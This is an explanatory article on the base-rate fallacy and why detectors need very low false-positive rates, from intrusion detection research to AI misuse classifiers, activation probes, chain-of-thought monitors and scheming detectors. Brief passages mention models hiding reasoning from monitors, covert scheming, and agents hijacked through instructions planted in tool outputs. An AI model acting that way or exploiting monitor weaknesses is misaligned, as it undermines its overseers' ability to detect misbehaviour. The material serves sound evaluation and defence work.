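# The base-rate fallacy and low-false-positive metrics in intrusion detection and AI safety monitoring

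## What an alarm is worth when the target is rare

The base-rate fallacy is the mistake of judging how likely something is from one piece of evidence while forgetting how common it is. It causes trouble for anyone who runs a detector, which is any procedure that examines items one by one and raises an alarm on some of them, such as a blood test or a spam filter. When the target is rare, nearly everything the detector examines is harmless, so a small error rate on the harmless items can produce more alarms than the real cases do. Doctors and statisticians have long known this. Stefan Axelsson showed in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), the journal version of a 1999 conference paper, that it also holds in computer security, because break-ins are a tiny share of the events a computer records.

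NIST's glossary entry *Intrusion detection and prevention system (IDPS)* describes intrusion detectors as software that monitors events in a computer system or network for signs of possible incidents. AI developers have since built their own detectors, and the same base-rate arithmetic applies to them. A misuse classifier judges whether a user's exchange with an AI system seeks or contains prohibited help. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes one for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. An activation probe is a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes as it processes text. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google already uses such probes against misuse. A chain-of-thought monitor is a model that reads another model's written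 reasoning to look for misbehaviour. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, consider this method valuable but under threat, because the newest models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. A scheming detector looks for an AI system that covertly pursues aims its developers or users did not intend. Storf, Barton-Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents*, expect scheming to be so rare that the false-alarm rate determines whether such a monitor is usable.

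### One million items

Suppose a detector examines 1,000,000 items, of which 1,000 are targets, meaning the things it is supposed to find. The base rate, written π, is the share of targets among all items examined, here 0.1%. Suppose also that the detector flags 70% of the targets and 1% of the harmless items.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets | 700 | 300 | 1,000 |
| Harmless items | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |
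| Total | 10,690 | 989,310 | 1,000,000 |

The true-positive rate (TPR), also called the detection rate or recall, is the share of targets that the detector flags, 700 out of 1,000, or 70%. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless items that it flags, 9,990 out of 999,000, or 1%. Each rate is calculated from one row of the table, but the person who answers the alarms works down the first column, which contains all the flagged items. Precision, which Axelsson calls the Bayesian detection rate, is the share of those flags that are real. Here it is only 700 out of 10,690, or 6.5%, so about fourteen alarms in fifteen are false.

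The flag rate is the share of all traffic that the detector flags, rightly or wrongly, and here it is 1.07%. An operator can measure it on a live system without knowing which items were targets. When targets are very rare, the flag rate is close to the FPR because nearly all the traffic is harmless.

Bayes' rule gives the precision at any base rate:

precision = (π × TPR) / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR)

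The top line is the true alarms and the bottom line is all the alarms, each as a share of everything examined. The rule is easier to handle in odds, which compare targets with harmless items, so that a base rate of 0.1% becomes odds of 1 to 999. Dividing the true alarms by the false ones gives

odds after a flag = odds before the flag × (TPR / FPR)

The last factor, the likelihood ratio, is 70 in the table because the detector is 70 times as likely to flag a target as to flag a harmless item. It raises the odds from 1:999 to 70:999, which is again a probability of 6.5%. A likelihood ratio of 70 is strong evidence by most standards, but the odds started very low.

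The odds form also explains why developers chain detectors together. In a cascade, a lightweight detector screens everything and passes suspicious items to one that uses more resources. If the two made mistakes independently, their likelihood ratios would multiply, so two detectors with a ratio of 70 each would have a combined ratio of 4,900. Real detectors rarely reach this, because a harmless item that closely resembles a target (a hard negative) tends to trigger both.

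### The 99% test

Axelsson explains the fallacy with a medical example. A test is positive for 99% of people who have a disease and negative for 99% of people who do not. One person in 10,000 has the disease. How likely is a patient who tests positive to have it?

If a million people take the test and 100 of them are ill, 99 of the ill people test positive. So do 9,999 of the 999,900 healthy people, or 1%. Only 99 of the 10,098 positive results are therefore correct, or about 1%. In terms of odds, the initial odds of being ill are 1 to 9,999, and multiplying them by the test's likelihood ratio of 99 gives 1 to 101. Axelsson writes that the result surprised him too.

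It is easy to answer 99% by confusing the probability of a positive result given the disease with the probability of the disease given a positive result. Trained people make this mistake too. Johnson and Tubau (2015), in *Comprehension and computation in Bayesian problem solving*, recount an experiment in which Casscells and colleagues gave physicians a similar problem, with a disease in 1 of 1,000 people and an FPR of 5%. Only 18% of the physicians gave the right answer, 2%, while 45% answered 95%. When Cosmides and Tooby later put the same problem to people in whole numbers (so many out of 1,000 are ill, so many healthy people test positive), 72% got it right. Johnson and Tubau are wary of "base-rate neglect" as a general explanation, because the typical error changes with the wording, and some people make the opposite mistake of answering with the base rate alone. Whatever the cause, counting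 items instead of combining percentages is an easy remedy.

Precision therefore depends on both the detector and the population it is used on. Habibzadeh (2025), in *Diagnostic tests performance indices*, applies the same blood test for prostate cancer, with a TPR of 72% and an FPR of 7%, to two age groups. Among 80-year-old men, for whom he assumes a base rate of 80%, over 97% of positive results are correct. Among 25-year-olds, for whom he assumes a base rate of 0.5%, fewer than 5% are correct.

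The calculation above follows textbooks in treating the TPR and FPR as fixed properties of the test, which is an approximation. Habibzadeh cites a review of 23 meta-analyses in which a test's FPR tended to rise where the disease was more common, while its TPR hardly changed. People tested in a hospital differ from those tested in a screening programme, and the healthy people in the two groups differ too.

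### How low the false-positive rate has to be

Half of all alarms are true when true and false alarms are equally common (π × TPR = (1 − π) × FPR). Solving for the FPR gives TPR × π / (1 − π). When the target is rare, 1 − π is almost 1, so the FPR must be no larger than about TPR × π for at least half of the alarms to be true. The next table applies the exact formula to a detector with a TPR of 0.7.

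| Base rate | FPR at which half of alarms are true | FPR at which 90% of alarms are true | Likelihood ratio for half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.71% | 0.079% | 99 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.070% | 0.0078% | 999 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.0070% | 0.00078% | 9,999 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.00070% | 0.000078% | 99,999 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.000070% | 0.0000078% | 999,999 |

An FPR of 1% is too high in every row. Raising the TPR helps little, since going from 0.7 to 1.0 relaxes the required FPR by a factor of about 1.4, while each step down the table tightens it by a factor of ten. Axelsson therefore concludes that one should measure false alarms against the number of intrusions one expects to detect, not against the number of false alarms that could occur.

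A precision of 50% is only a convenient benchmark. If checking an alarm takes a few seconds and a missed target could be a catastrophe, 5% may be acceptable, but even 50% may be far too low when every alarm cuts off a paying customer.

Rates this small are also hard to measure. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, tested one detector that raised no false alarms on 825 harmless items. Its true FPR could be as high as about 0.4% and still produce that result by chance. If the FPR is no higher than that, precision is at least 77% at a base rate of 2%, but the guaranteed minimum falls to about 15% at a base rate of 0.1%. Showing that a detector meets the last row of the table would take millions of harmless examples.

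### The likelihood ratio wall

Pollanen (2026), in *The Likelihood Ratio Wall*, turns the odds form into a general bound. To reach a precision of α at a base rate of π, a detector needs

likelihood ratio ≥ α / (1 − α) × (1 − π) / π

The proof takes one line. For a flag to be right with probability at least α, the odds after the flag must be at least α to 1 − α, and dividing these by the odds before it gives the minimum likelihood ratio, the true-positive rate over the false-positive rate. At a base rate of 1%, a flag needs a ratio of 99 to be right half the time, and at 5% it needs 19. Pollanen acknowledges that the formula is standard in epidemiology. The new contribution is to apply it to the tools that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will commit a violent offense if released before trial.

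One such tool is COMPAS. In public data on 4,743 people from Broward County, Florida, its "high risk" flag for violence has a TPR of 39.6% and an FPR of 9.2%, which gives a likelihood ratio of 4.3. Its precision was 47% in that dataset, where 17.3% of people counted as violent reoffenders. That count uses a broader definition than the one that matters for pretrial release, where Pollanen puts the usual base rate at 2% to 5%. With the same likelihood ratio, precision falls to 18% at a base rate of 5% and to 8% at 2%.

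Pollanen proves that recalibration, the usual way to repair a tool by adjusting its scores, does not improve its likelihood ratio. Recalibration rescales a detector's scores so that a stated risk of 20% comes true 20% of the time, but it keeps everyone in the same order. Every cut-off on the old scale therefore has a matching cut-off on the new one that flags exactly the same people and has the same likelihood ratio.

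The COMPAS figures come from one county and one cut-off. A stricter cut-off can raise the ratio, but it flags fewer people and misses more real cases. Other detectors can meet the bound, depending on the base rate. One with a TPR of 70% and an FPR of 0.1% has a ratio of 700, which is well above the bound at a base rate of 1% but below it at 1 in 1,000.

### What accuracy and AUROC leave out

Accuracy is the share of all items that a detector judges correctly. In the table of a million items it is just under 99%. A detector that never raises an alarm would score 99.9%, because it is wrong only about the 1,000 targets. The 99% medical test has an accuracy of 99% in any population, whether the disease affects one person in two or one in 10,000. *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* (Saito and Rehmsmeier, 2015) makes the same point with twenty items. When the number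 of targets falls from ten to five and the TPR and FPR stay constant, accuracy remains 0.6 but precision drops from 0.6 to 0.33.

The other common summary is the AUROC, the area under the ROC ("receiver operating characteristic") curve. Most detectors give each item a score and raise an alarm when the score is above a threshold the operator chooses. A higher threshold means fewer false alarms but also fewer targets caught. The ROC curve plots the TPR against the FPR over all possible thresholds, and the area under it is 0.5 for random guessing and 1.0 for a perfect detector. The AUROC equals the chance that a randomly chosen target scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless item. Because this comparison always uses one of each, the AUROC doesn't depend on how rare targets are.

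Abbasi and colleagues' work on AI agents shows how much a detector's precision can fall when attacks are rare. These agents are models that carry out tasks by calling tools such as mail clients and payment services, and an attacker can hijack them by planting instructions in what the tools return. One of the detectors has an AUROC of 0.879. At its threshold it flags 77.1% of hijacked sessions and 19.2% of harmless ones, a likelihood ratio of 4.0, slightly worse than that of COMPAS. About half the sessions in the test set were attacks, so about 80% of its alarms there would be correct. If attackers hijacked 2% of sessions, precision would be 7.6%, or 12.2 false alarms for every true one. At 0.1%, precision would be 0.4%. Attacks or other anomalies were also common in the eleven published evaluations that Abbasi and colleagues audited, making up between 16% and 86% of the test samples.

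Precision depends on the kind of harmless sessions as well as their number. The same detector flagged 11.8% of ordinary harmless sessions but 38.7% of the hard negatives. At a 2% base rate, precision would be 11.7% if every harmless session were ordinary and 3.9% if every one were a hard negative.

Another weakness of AUROC for rare targets is that it averages over all FPRs, most of which are too high for any operator to tolerate. The part of the curve below an FPR of 0.1% contributes at most 0.001 to the area, so a detector's performance there barely affects its score. The alternative is to report the TPR at a low FPR, which is the share of targets the detector still catches when its threshold is set to give a small fixed FPR, such as 0.1%. Together, the two rates give the likelihood ratio at a threshold someone might use.

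The base rate still has to come from another source, and often nobody knows it. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for monitors that try to predict unethical actions by AI models, assumes a base rate of 8%, a figure borrowed from the share of malicious requests among users because nothing closer was available. It sets targets of at least 70% precision and at least 75% TPR, and none of the models tested met both. A monitor that just met them would have a likelihood ratio of about 27. If the true base rate were 0.1%, that monitor's precision would be under 3%.

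The base rate also depends on the unit of analysis, which may be a log record, a message, a conversation or an account. Suppose 1,000 accounts send 100 messages each, and five of those messages, all from one malicious account, are harmful. The base rate is then 1 in 1,000 for accounts but 1 in 20,000 for messages. To reach the same precision at the same TPR, a detector that classifies messages needs an FPR about twenty times lower than one that classifies accounts.

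## Axelsson's computer installation, 1999

In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (1999), Axelsson imagines a small computer installation with a few tens of workstations, a few servers and a couple of dozen users. With security logging switched on, the machines produce about 1,000,000 audit records a day, each recording an action by a user or program. One security officer, who probably has other duties, responds to the alarms.

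### Two intrusions a day

Axelsson thinks one or two attempted break-ins a day is realistic for a site of this size, and he calculates with two. From an earlier study of the traces that attacks leave in UNIX logs, he estimates that an average intrusion affects ten records. That makes 20 intrusive records in 1,000,000, a base rate of 2 in 100,000. He then treats every ten records as one "event", so the detector judges 100,000 events a day, two of which are intrusions. The base rate stays the same, and Bayes' rule becomes

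precision = (0.00002 × TPR) / (0.00002 × TPR + 0.99998 × FPR)

| FPR | False alarms a day | Precision if TPR = 1.0 | Precision if TPR = 0.7 | Precision if TPR = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.1 | 95% | 93% | 91% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 | 67% | 58% | 50% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10 | 17% | 12% | 9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 2.0% | 1.4% | 1.0% |

At an FPR of 1 in 100,000, a detector that catches every intrusion is right in two-thirds of its alarms (Axelsson gives 66%). With a TPR of 0.7, which he considers more realistic, it is right in 58%. At 100 false alarms a day, which the officer might consider manageable, precision is about 2% at best because there are only two intrusions to find. Axelsson expects that by then nobody will care when the alarm goes off.

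The detection rate has little effect on precision because two intrusions a day can produce at most two true alarms. Going from a TPR of 0.7 to perfect detection adds only 0.6 of a true alarm a day, while the number of false alarms can range from zero to 99,998.

The officer learns almost nothing when the detector raises no alarm. With a TPR of 0.7, the absence of an alarm raises the probability that an event is harmless only from 99.998% to about 99.9994%. Axelsson calls this the base-rate fallacy in reverse.

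The ROC curve therefore has to rise from the bottom left corner, where the detector flags nothing, to a TPR of 0.7 by the time the FPR reaches 1 in 100,000. On a graph one metre square, it would have to climb 70 centimetres within a hundredth of a millimetre of the left edge. A straight line from the corner to that point has a slope of 70,000, which is also the detector's likelihood ratio. For half of the alarms to be true, the slope must be 49,999. A line that steep reaches the top of the graph at an FPR of about 2 in 100,000, so a detector with a higher FPR raises mostly false alarms even if it catches every intrusion.

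### How published detectors compared

The two main kinds of detector at the time were signature detectors, which look for patterns listed in advance as signs of an attack, and anomaly detectors, which learn what is normal for a user or machine and flag whatever is unusual. Anomaly detectors can in principle catch attacks that nobody has seen before. In 1999 Axelsson doubted that even signature detectors, which had the better reputation for avoiding false alarms, could reach a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 with a TPR of 0.5 to 0.7. In the 2000 version of the paper, he checked this against three published studies, using the result most favorable to the detector where a study gave a range.

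The largest was an evaluation that MIT's Lincoln Laboratory ran in 1998 for DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency. Lippmann, Fried and colleagues describe it in *Evaluating Intrusion Detection Systems*. They simulated the network traffic of a small Air Force base, using software to imitate hundreds of secretaries, programmers and managers. Developers tuned their systems on seven weeks of traffic with the attacks labelled, then had to find 120 attacks in two further weeks of unlabelled traffic. The traffic included about 66,000 normal network sessions a day, so dividing a system's daily false alarms by 66,000 gives its FPR. We can then use the FPR to calculate precision both at the test's rate of 12 attacks a day and at Axelsson's base rate.

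| System | TPR | False alarms a day | FPR | Precision in the test | Precision at 2 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 75% | under 2 | under 0.003% | over 82% | over 33% |
| Second | 64% | 20 | 0.030% | 28% | 4.1% |
| Third | 45% | 46 | 0.070% | 11% | 1.3% |

The best system was thus within about a factor of three of Axelsson's standard, while the others missed it by factors of 30 and 70. Even the best result needs some discounting, because the top systems mostly recognised attacks that had appeared in their training data. In two of the four attack categories, they caught fewer than 25% of new attacks at ten false alarms a day. False alarms did not rise correspondingly, but Axelsson suspects this was because the organisers had varied the attacks and left the background traffic much the same. A detector that defined normal traffic too narrowly would then have had no unfamiliar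 harmless traffic to flag by mistake. He could not check this because US export restrictions prevented him from getting the data.

His second source, *Detecting Intrusions Using System Calls* (Warrender, Forrest and Pearlmutter, 1999), studied the sequences of requests that programs make to the operating system. Most of its data came from machines in everyday use. Two of the methods it tested came close to the standard: RIPPER, which learns rules from examples, and a hidden Markov model, a statistical model of sequences. Axelsson was reluctant to generalise from these results because they depended on one way of selecting data. His third source, a 1993 theoretical study by Helman and Liepins, plotted results for two anomaly detectors. Both had FPRs at least ten times too high, although one was supposed to be close to the best possible under the circumstances.

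Several detectors had false-positive rates between ten and a thousand times higher than the standard, and some of those still caught fewer than 70% of intrusions. Axelsson calculates that between one in ten and one in a thousand of their alarms would be true. He concludes that anomaly detection needs to improve a great deal and that the results for signature detection are less clear.

Axelsson's verdict on anomaly detection rests mainly on limited evidence from Helman and Liepins. In the DARPA evaluation, one anomaly detector caught all 22 attacks in which an ordinary user of a particular machine tried to gain administrator privileges, with slightly more than ten false alarms a day. That is still too many if there are only two intrusions a day, but it is better than one would expect from the 1993 results.

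### The guesses behind the standard

The figure of 1 in 100,000 depends on Axelsson's hypothetical installation. He calls its probabilities subjective and asks for measurements to replace them. The 1999 paper takes its frequencies from an early presentation of the DARPA evaluation, but the organisers of a simulation choose how many attacks it contains. The final test data contained about 18 attacks per 100,000 sessions, nine times Axelsson's base rate. A site with that many intrusions could tolerate an FPR nine times higher. Axelsson expected real base rates to fall, because faster computers would write more records and he doubted that intrusions would increase as quickly.

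The tolerance for false alarms is also borrowed from other fields. In 2000 Axelsson assumed that the officer could cope with only a few alarms if about half of them were false. Nobody had run experiments on this with intrusion detectors, so he turned to research on people who run power stations, paper mills, steel mills and large ships. He took it to show that 50% was generous, because most operators would by then have lost faith in the device. He also cites a 1940s US Marine Corps sabotage manual, which advises getting past an electronic alarm during working hours, when the guards are used to false ones. This evidence plausibly applies to someone reading computer logs, but that is still a guess. If the officer would put up with nine false alarms for every true one, a detector with a TPR of 0.7 could have an FPR of about 1 in 8,000. The second and third systems in the DARPA evaluation would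 not meet even that looser limit.

Critics objected to Axelsson's choice of unit. *Testing Intrusion Detection Systems* (McHugh, 2000) reports their argument that a detector can ignore most traffic, because many kinds of network message cannot contain the attacks it looks for. The detector then makes fewer decisions, so its FPR can be higher for the same precision. Suppose a filter removes 90% of the events in Axelsson's installation without removing any intrusions. Two in every 10,000 remaining events are then intrusions, and an FPR of 1 in 10,000 gives the same precision as 1 in 100,000 did before.

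The critics are right about the rate, but the officer would notice no difference, because there would still be one false alarm a day. With two intrusions a day, half of the alarms can be true only if at most two are false, whether the detector judges records, events or sessions.

McHugh partly accepts the criticism. He holds that the unit should be the data the detector uses to make one decision. This is the packet for a program that searches single packets (the small pieces in which data crosses a network), and the session for one that follows a whole connection. DARPA had set its researchers a goal of a 0.1% false-alarm rate, and McHugh observes that it still had to specify 0.1% of what. Lippmann and colleagues avoided that question by counting false alarms per day, but this count depends on how busy the network is. The simulated base carried only tens of kilobits per second, and McHugh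 estimates that the same detectors might raise ten to a hundred times as many false alarms a day on a network carrying megabits per second.

Axelsson also assumes that an intrusion is short. This fits a break-in that takes seconds, but someone working for days with a stolen password leaves far more than ten records, and a detector that misses one suspicious act may catch the next. He concedes that his scenario fits such intruders less well, but defends it as a description of the many attacks, often over a network, in which nobody has had time to observe the intruder beforehand.

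Axelsson left open whether detectors could meet the standard. He ends the 2000 paper by saying that proving they cannot would take as much work as proving they can.

### Letting cost set the threshold

In 2001 John Gaffney and Jacob Ulvila proposed choosing the threshold by expected cost, which removes the need to pick a target precision such as 50%. Ulvila and Gaffney developed the method in *Evaluation of Intrusion Detection Systems* (2003), where they rejected judging a detector by a required level of false alarms, an approach they attributed to Axelsson.

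Let F be the cost of responding to a false alarm, including the officer's time and any disruption to users, and let M be the cost of missing an intrusion. If the officer responds to every alarm, the expected cost per event is

cost = (1 − π) × FPR × F + π × (1 − TPR) × M

Now lower the threshold slightly, so that both the FPR and the TPR rise. The additional false alarms cost (1 − π) × F times the rise in FPR. The additional catches save π × M times the rise in TPR. Lowering the threshold is worthwhile as long as the saving is larger than the cost, and the two are equal when

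rise in TPR / rise in FPR = ((1 − π) / π) × (F / M)

The left-hand side is the slope of the ROC curve, so the best threshold is the one at which the curve has this slope. In Axelsson's installation (1 − π) / π is 49,999. If a miss is as bad as a false alarm, the best slope is 49,999, which is also the slope the line from the corner must have for a precision of 50%. If a miss is 500 times as bad, the ratio in Ulvila and Gaffney's examples, the best slope is about 100 and the threshold can be much lower.

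One of their example detectors, modelled on a system from the DARPA evaluation, has five possible settings. The next table applies its strictest and loosest settings to Axelsson's 100,000 events and two intrusions a day. A false alarm counts as 1 and a miss as 500.

| Setting | False alarms a day | Intrusions missed a day | Precision | Cost a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No detector | 0 | 2 | – | 1,000 |
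| Strictest (TPR 0.60, FPR 0.002%) | 2 | 0.80 | 37.5% | 402 |
| Loosest (TPR 0.72, FPR 0.015%) | 15 | 0.56 | 8.8% | 295 |

The loosest setting does the least total harm, although more than nine in ten of its alarms are false. It beats the strictest setting whenever a miss is more than about 54 times as harmful as a false alarm. In general, responding to an alarm is worthwhile if the probability that it is true exceeds F / (F + M), where F is the harm from a false alarm and M is the harm from a miss. Here that threshold is 0.2%.

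This is a good answer to anyone who treats 50% as a fixed rule, but it assumes that the officer responds to every alarm. Axelsson worried that people stop responding when most alarms are false. If the officer checks every alarm at the strictest setting but randomly skips more than about 15% of them at the loosest, the loosest setting becomes the more expensive one. The costs are also hard to obtain. Ulvila and Gaffney acknowledge that companies are reluctant to share them and recommend that each organisation estimate its own.

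The same method changes the advice on combining two detectors that make independent errors. Responding only when both raise an alarm gives high precision, but Ulvila and Gaffney find that this rule has the lower expected cost only when intrusions are extremely rare. Above a certain base rate, responding when either raises an alarm has the lower expected cost. For two copies of the detector in the table, with a miss costing 500, that base rate is about 2.5 in ten million, far below Axelsson's. At 6.5 in 100,000, responding to either alarm has less than a third of the expected cost of relying on one detector.

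They used a base rate of 6.5 intrusions per 100,000 sessions to represent the DARPA test, counting 43 intrusions in 660,000 sessions. Lippmann and colleagues report 120 attacks, of which 43 were denial-of-service attacks. Using 120 would strengthen the case for responding to either alarm.

### Waiting for another alarm

The officer can wait after an alarm before deciding whether to act. In *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches*, Ögüt, Cavusoglu and Raghunathan (2008) consider systems where few users are hackers. Acting on every alarm wastes money on false ones, but the detector is useless if every alarm is ignored. They derive the optimal waiting time with dynamic programming, a method for finding the best sequence of decisions under uncertainty.

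Waiting helps because each further alarm about the same user raises the odds that the user is a hacker. If one user in 1,000 is a hacker and an alarm has a likelihood ratio of 70, a second, independent alarm raises the probability from 6.5% to 83%. But alarms about the same user are seldom independent, because whatever made a harmless user look suspicious the first time may still be present the next.

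The optimal policy is difficult to apply in many situations, so Ögüt and colleagues also analyse a "myopic" policy, which looks only a short way ahead. In their simulations it behaved much like the optimal policy and did better than two types often used in practice, Bayes policies and "m-strike" policies. Judging by the name, m-strike policies act after a fixed number of alarms. Waiting for more alarms gives a real intruder more time, and it does not help against an attack that ends before a second alarm can sound.

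### Erbacher's recount

Two decades after Axelsson, Erbacher (2022), of the US Army Research Laboratory, complained in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* that the field had forgotten the lesson. He repeated the calculation for a larger network, using packets as the unit. He started from a 2011 figure of 2.5 terabytes of incoming data a day, which is nearly 120 million packets an hour at about 871 bytes each. He assumed that false alarms make up 0.37% of all packets, a share he took from a 2018 paper and considered perhaps optimistic. That produces about 442,000 false alarms an hour. An analyst can examine 12 an hour, so each shift would need about 37,000 analysts for one detector.

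Erbacher intends the total to be absurd, but much of its size comes from counting packets. One file transfer can contain thousands of packets, and an analyst who recognises it as harmless can dismiss them together. Erbacher admits that sessions are less of a problem. Still, a detector that judged each packet separately on this network would raise about 1,200 false alarms an hour even if it met Axelsson's standard of 1 in 100,000, enough work for 100 analysts.

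Companies deal with far fewer alerts than this. Erbacher cites a survey by the security firm FireEye in which 37% of security executives at large companies reported more than 10,000 alerts a month, or at least 14 an hour. False alarms made up 52% of those alerts, close to the level at which Axelsson expected people to start ignoring them.

In his review of the research literature, he found that authors mean different things by "false alarm rate", which is a more basic obstacle to learning from published results. The following table applies five of the definitions he found to the detector with a TPR of 70% and an FPR of 1%, examining a million items that include 1,000 targets.

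| Definition of "false alarm rate" | Result |
|---|---|
| False alarms as a share of harmless items (the FPR) | 1% |
| False alarms as a share of all alarms | 93.5% |
| Missed targets as a share of all targets | 30% |
| Average of the FPR and the share of targets missed | 15.5% |
| Sum of the FPR and the share of targets missed | 31% |

Erbacher points out that the last three make no sense as rates of false alarms, because a missed target raises no alarm. He also found a survey that compared such figures as though they measured the same thing. Axelsson defines the false alarm rate as the FPR, but when he writes that an officer cannot cope with a rate of 50%, he means the share of alarms that are false. Erbacher would abandon the terms "false alarm rate" and "detection rate" and have authors publish the raw counts so that readers can calculate whatever they need. Many of his examples came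 from the first five pages of a Google Scholar search, so they show that the confusion exists in prominent papers, but not how common it is.

He also wants researchers to study false alarms as closely as they study successful detections. Some might be easy to remove beforehand, such as packets from a verified private connection, and others afterwards, such as repeated alerts. According to Erbacher, nobody has validated the claim, often made in defense of noisy detectors, that an analyst can dismiss most false alarms at a glance. Testing it on the usual data would not settle the matter, because they contain far too many attacks. In one set he cites, attacks make up 40% of the data.

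## An audit of thirty machine-learning security papers

Erbacher took many of his examples from the first pages of a Google Scholar search. Arp, Quiring and colleagues chose papers more systematically for *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2022). They skimmed ten years of papers from the four leading security conferences and picked 30 that rely heavily on machine learning, in which a program learns from examples how to tell attacks from harmless activity. Six of the papers are about malware (malicious software), four about network intrusions and four about finding vulnerabilities in code. The rest cover other topics, including social network abuse and online scams.

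Six researchers reviewed the papers, with two assigned to each. The two worked independently, marking each of ten pitfalls as present, partly present, not present or unclear from the text. They then discussed the paper with a third reviewer, who could settle disputes. If doubt remained, they chose the milder label. The researchers revised their criteria twice and re-evaluated every finished review each time. Before they settled any disputes, their agreement was 0.832 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Researchers usually treat values above 0.8 as reliable. But the reviewers had refined the criteria together, so outsiders might have labeled some papers differently.

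The ten pitfalls are unrepresentative data, wrong labels, training on information that would be unavailable in practice, relying on irrelevant patterns that happen to separate attacks from harmless items, tuning settings on the test data, missing or weak comparisons with other methods, inappropriate performance measures, the base-rate fallacy, testing only in the laboratory, and ignoring attackers who target the detector itself. Every paper had at least three, and the papers discussed only 22% of the instances. The sample included papers by members of the team, and Arp and colleagues acknowledge finding pitfalls in those too.

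### Wrong measures and wrong readings

Inappropriate performance measures were fully present in 10 of the 30 papers (33%) and partly present in six more. A measure is inappropriate if it does not account for the conditions in which the detector will work, such as the rarity of attacks or the need for few false alarms.

Arp and colleagues demonstrate the problem with Drebin, a detector of malicious Android apps. They combined 10,000 harmless apps from Google Play with 1,000 malicious ones, which came from Chinese app stores in one dataset and from Google Play in the other. Drebin caught 96.4% of the malware in the first dataset but only 84.6% in the second, so it missed about four times as much. Its accuracy fell only from 99.4% to 98.0%. In the first dataset, the detector had partly learned to recognise which store an app came from, and a reader who saw only the accuracy would not suspect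 this.

AUROC can hide differences of a similar size. The team compared three detectors of vulnerable code with AUROCs between 0.982 and 0.986. At an FPR of 2.9%, one caught 82% of the vulnerable snippets and another caught 96%.

The reviewers found the base-rate fallacy fully present in three of the thirty papers (10%) and cleared 16. In the other 11, it was partly present or the text was unclear. Arp and colleagues distinguish it from the previous pitfall because the mistake is in interpreting the numbers rather than choosing them. A paper can report a valid TPR and FPR and still commit the fallacy by calling an FPR of 1% low when only one event in 100,000 is an attack.

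The team also surveyed 135 authors from the 30 papers, and 49 replied, representing 13 papers. All of them accepted that their paper might have at least one pitfall, and on average they admitted to 2.77, but their overall agreement with the reviewers' findings was only 63%. The base-rate fallacy occurs frequently in security papers generally, according to 77% of respondents, but the reviewers found it fully present in only 10% of the papers they audited. The reviewers' leniency probably explains part of the gap. They counted a pitfall only if the text or the accompanying material clearly showed it, and they cleared papers that had narrowed their claims to allow for it. Authors who agreed with the audit may also have been more likely to reply. Only 46% of respondents thought the fallacy was easy to avoid.

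### Two curves from the same scores

Arp and colleagues use an artificial dataset with 100 harmless items for every attack to show how a detector can look excellent on one graph and poor on another. At one threshold the detector catches 99% of the attacks and flags 1% of the harmless items. On the ROC curve this point lies almost in the top left corner, where a perfect detector would be.

A precision-recall curve plots precision against recall (the TPR) as the threshold changes. With 100 attacks and 10,000 harmless items, the detector raises 99 true alarms and 100 false ones. Its precision is just under 50%, so the threshold that was nearly perfect on the ROC curve is only about halfway up the precision-recall graph.

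Making harmless items a hundred times as common would not change the ROC curve, but precision at this threshold would drop from 50% to about 1%. Arp and colleagues consider the detector impractical for many security uses even at the original ratio. That seems a little harsh, since Axelsson was prepared to accept half of all alarms being false, and the operator could also raise the threshold, which would reduce false alarms but lose some detections. The precision-recall curve shows this trade-off.

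### Testing on an unrealistic mix

Precision is informative only if the test data contain a realistic share of attacks. *TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018) examines what happens when Android malware detectors are tested on data with an unrealistic share of malware. It calls this error spatial bias and distinguishes it from the base-rate fallacy. The fallacy is relying on the TPR and FPR even though attacks are rare, whereas spatial bias distorts even a well-chosen measure such as precision.

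A realistic test needs an estimate of how common malware is. For Android apps, the estimates were about 6% from an industry source, 6% to 10% from Google's 2017 security report, and 18.8% from the records of AndroZoo, a large research collection of apps. Pendlebury and colleagues chose 10% and assembled 129,728 apps, with malware making up that share. They note that malware is not rare in every setting, citing studies of desktop software downloads in which most download addresses were malicious.

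They trained Drebin and another published detector, MaMaDroid, on apps from 2014 and tested them on apps from 2015 and 2016. They then randomly removed harmless apps from the test set until 90% of it was malware. The table gives the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and TPR, which is high only when both are high.

| Detector | Malware in training data | F1 with 10% malware in test | F1 with 90% malware in test |
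|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin | 10% | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| Drebin | 90% | 0.45 | 0.94 |
| MaMaDroid | 10% | 0.32 | 0.33 |
| MaMaDroid | 90% | 0.30 | 0.96 |

The scores of 0.94 and 0.96 are less impressive than they look, because a rule that flags every app would score 0.95 on a test set with 90% malware. The same rule would score 0.18 if only 10% of the test set were malware.

Since removing harmless apps at random should change neither the TPR nor the FPR, the two scores in each table row allow a rough estimate of both rates. MaMaDroid, when trained on 90% malware, must have flagged about 97% of the malicious apps and about half of the harmless ones. Its precision would be around 95% in the unrealistic test and 18% in the realistic one. The versions trained on 10% malware missed over half of the malware but raised few false alarms, so the larger share of harmless apps in the realistic test barely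 changed their scores.

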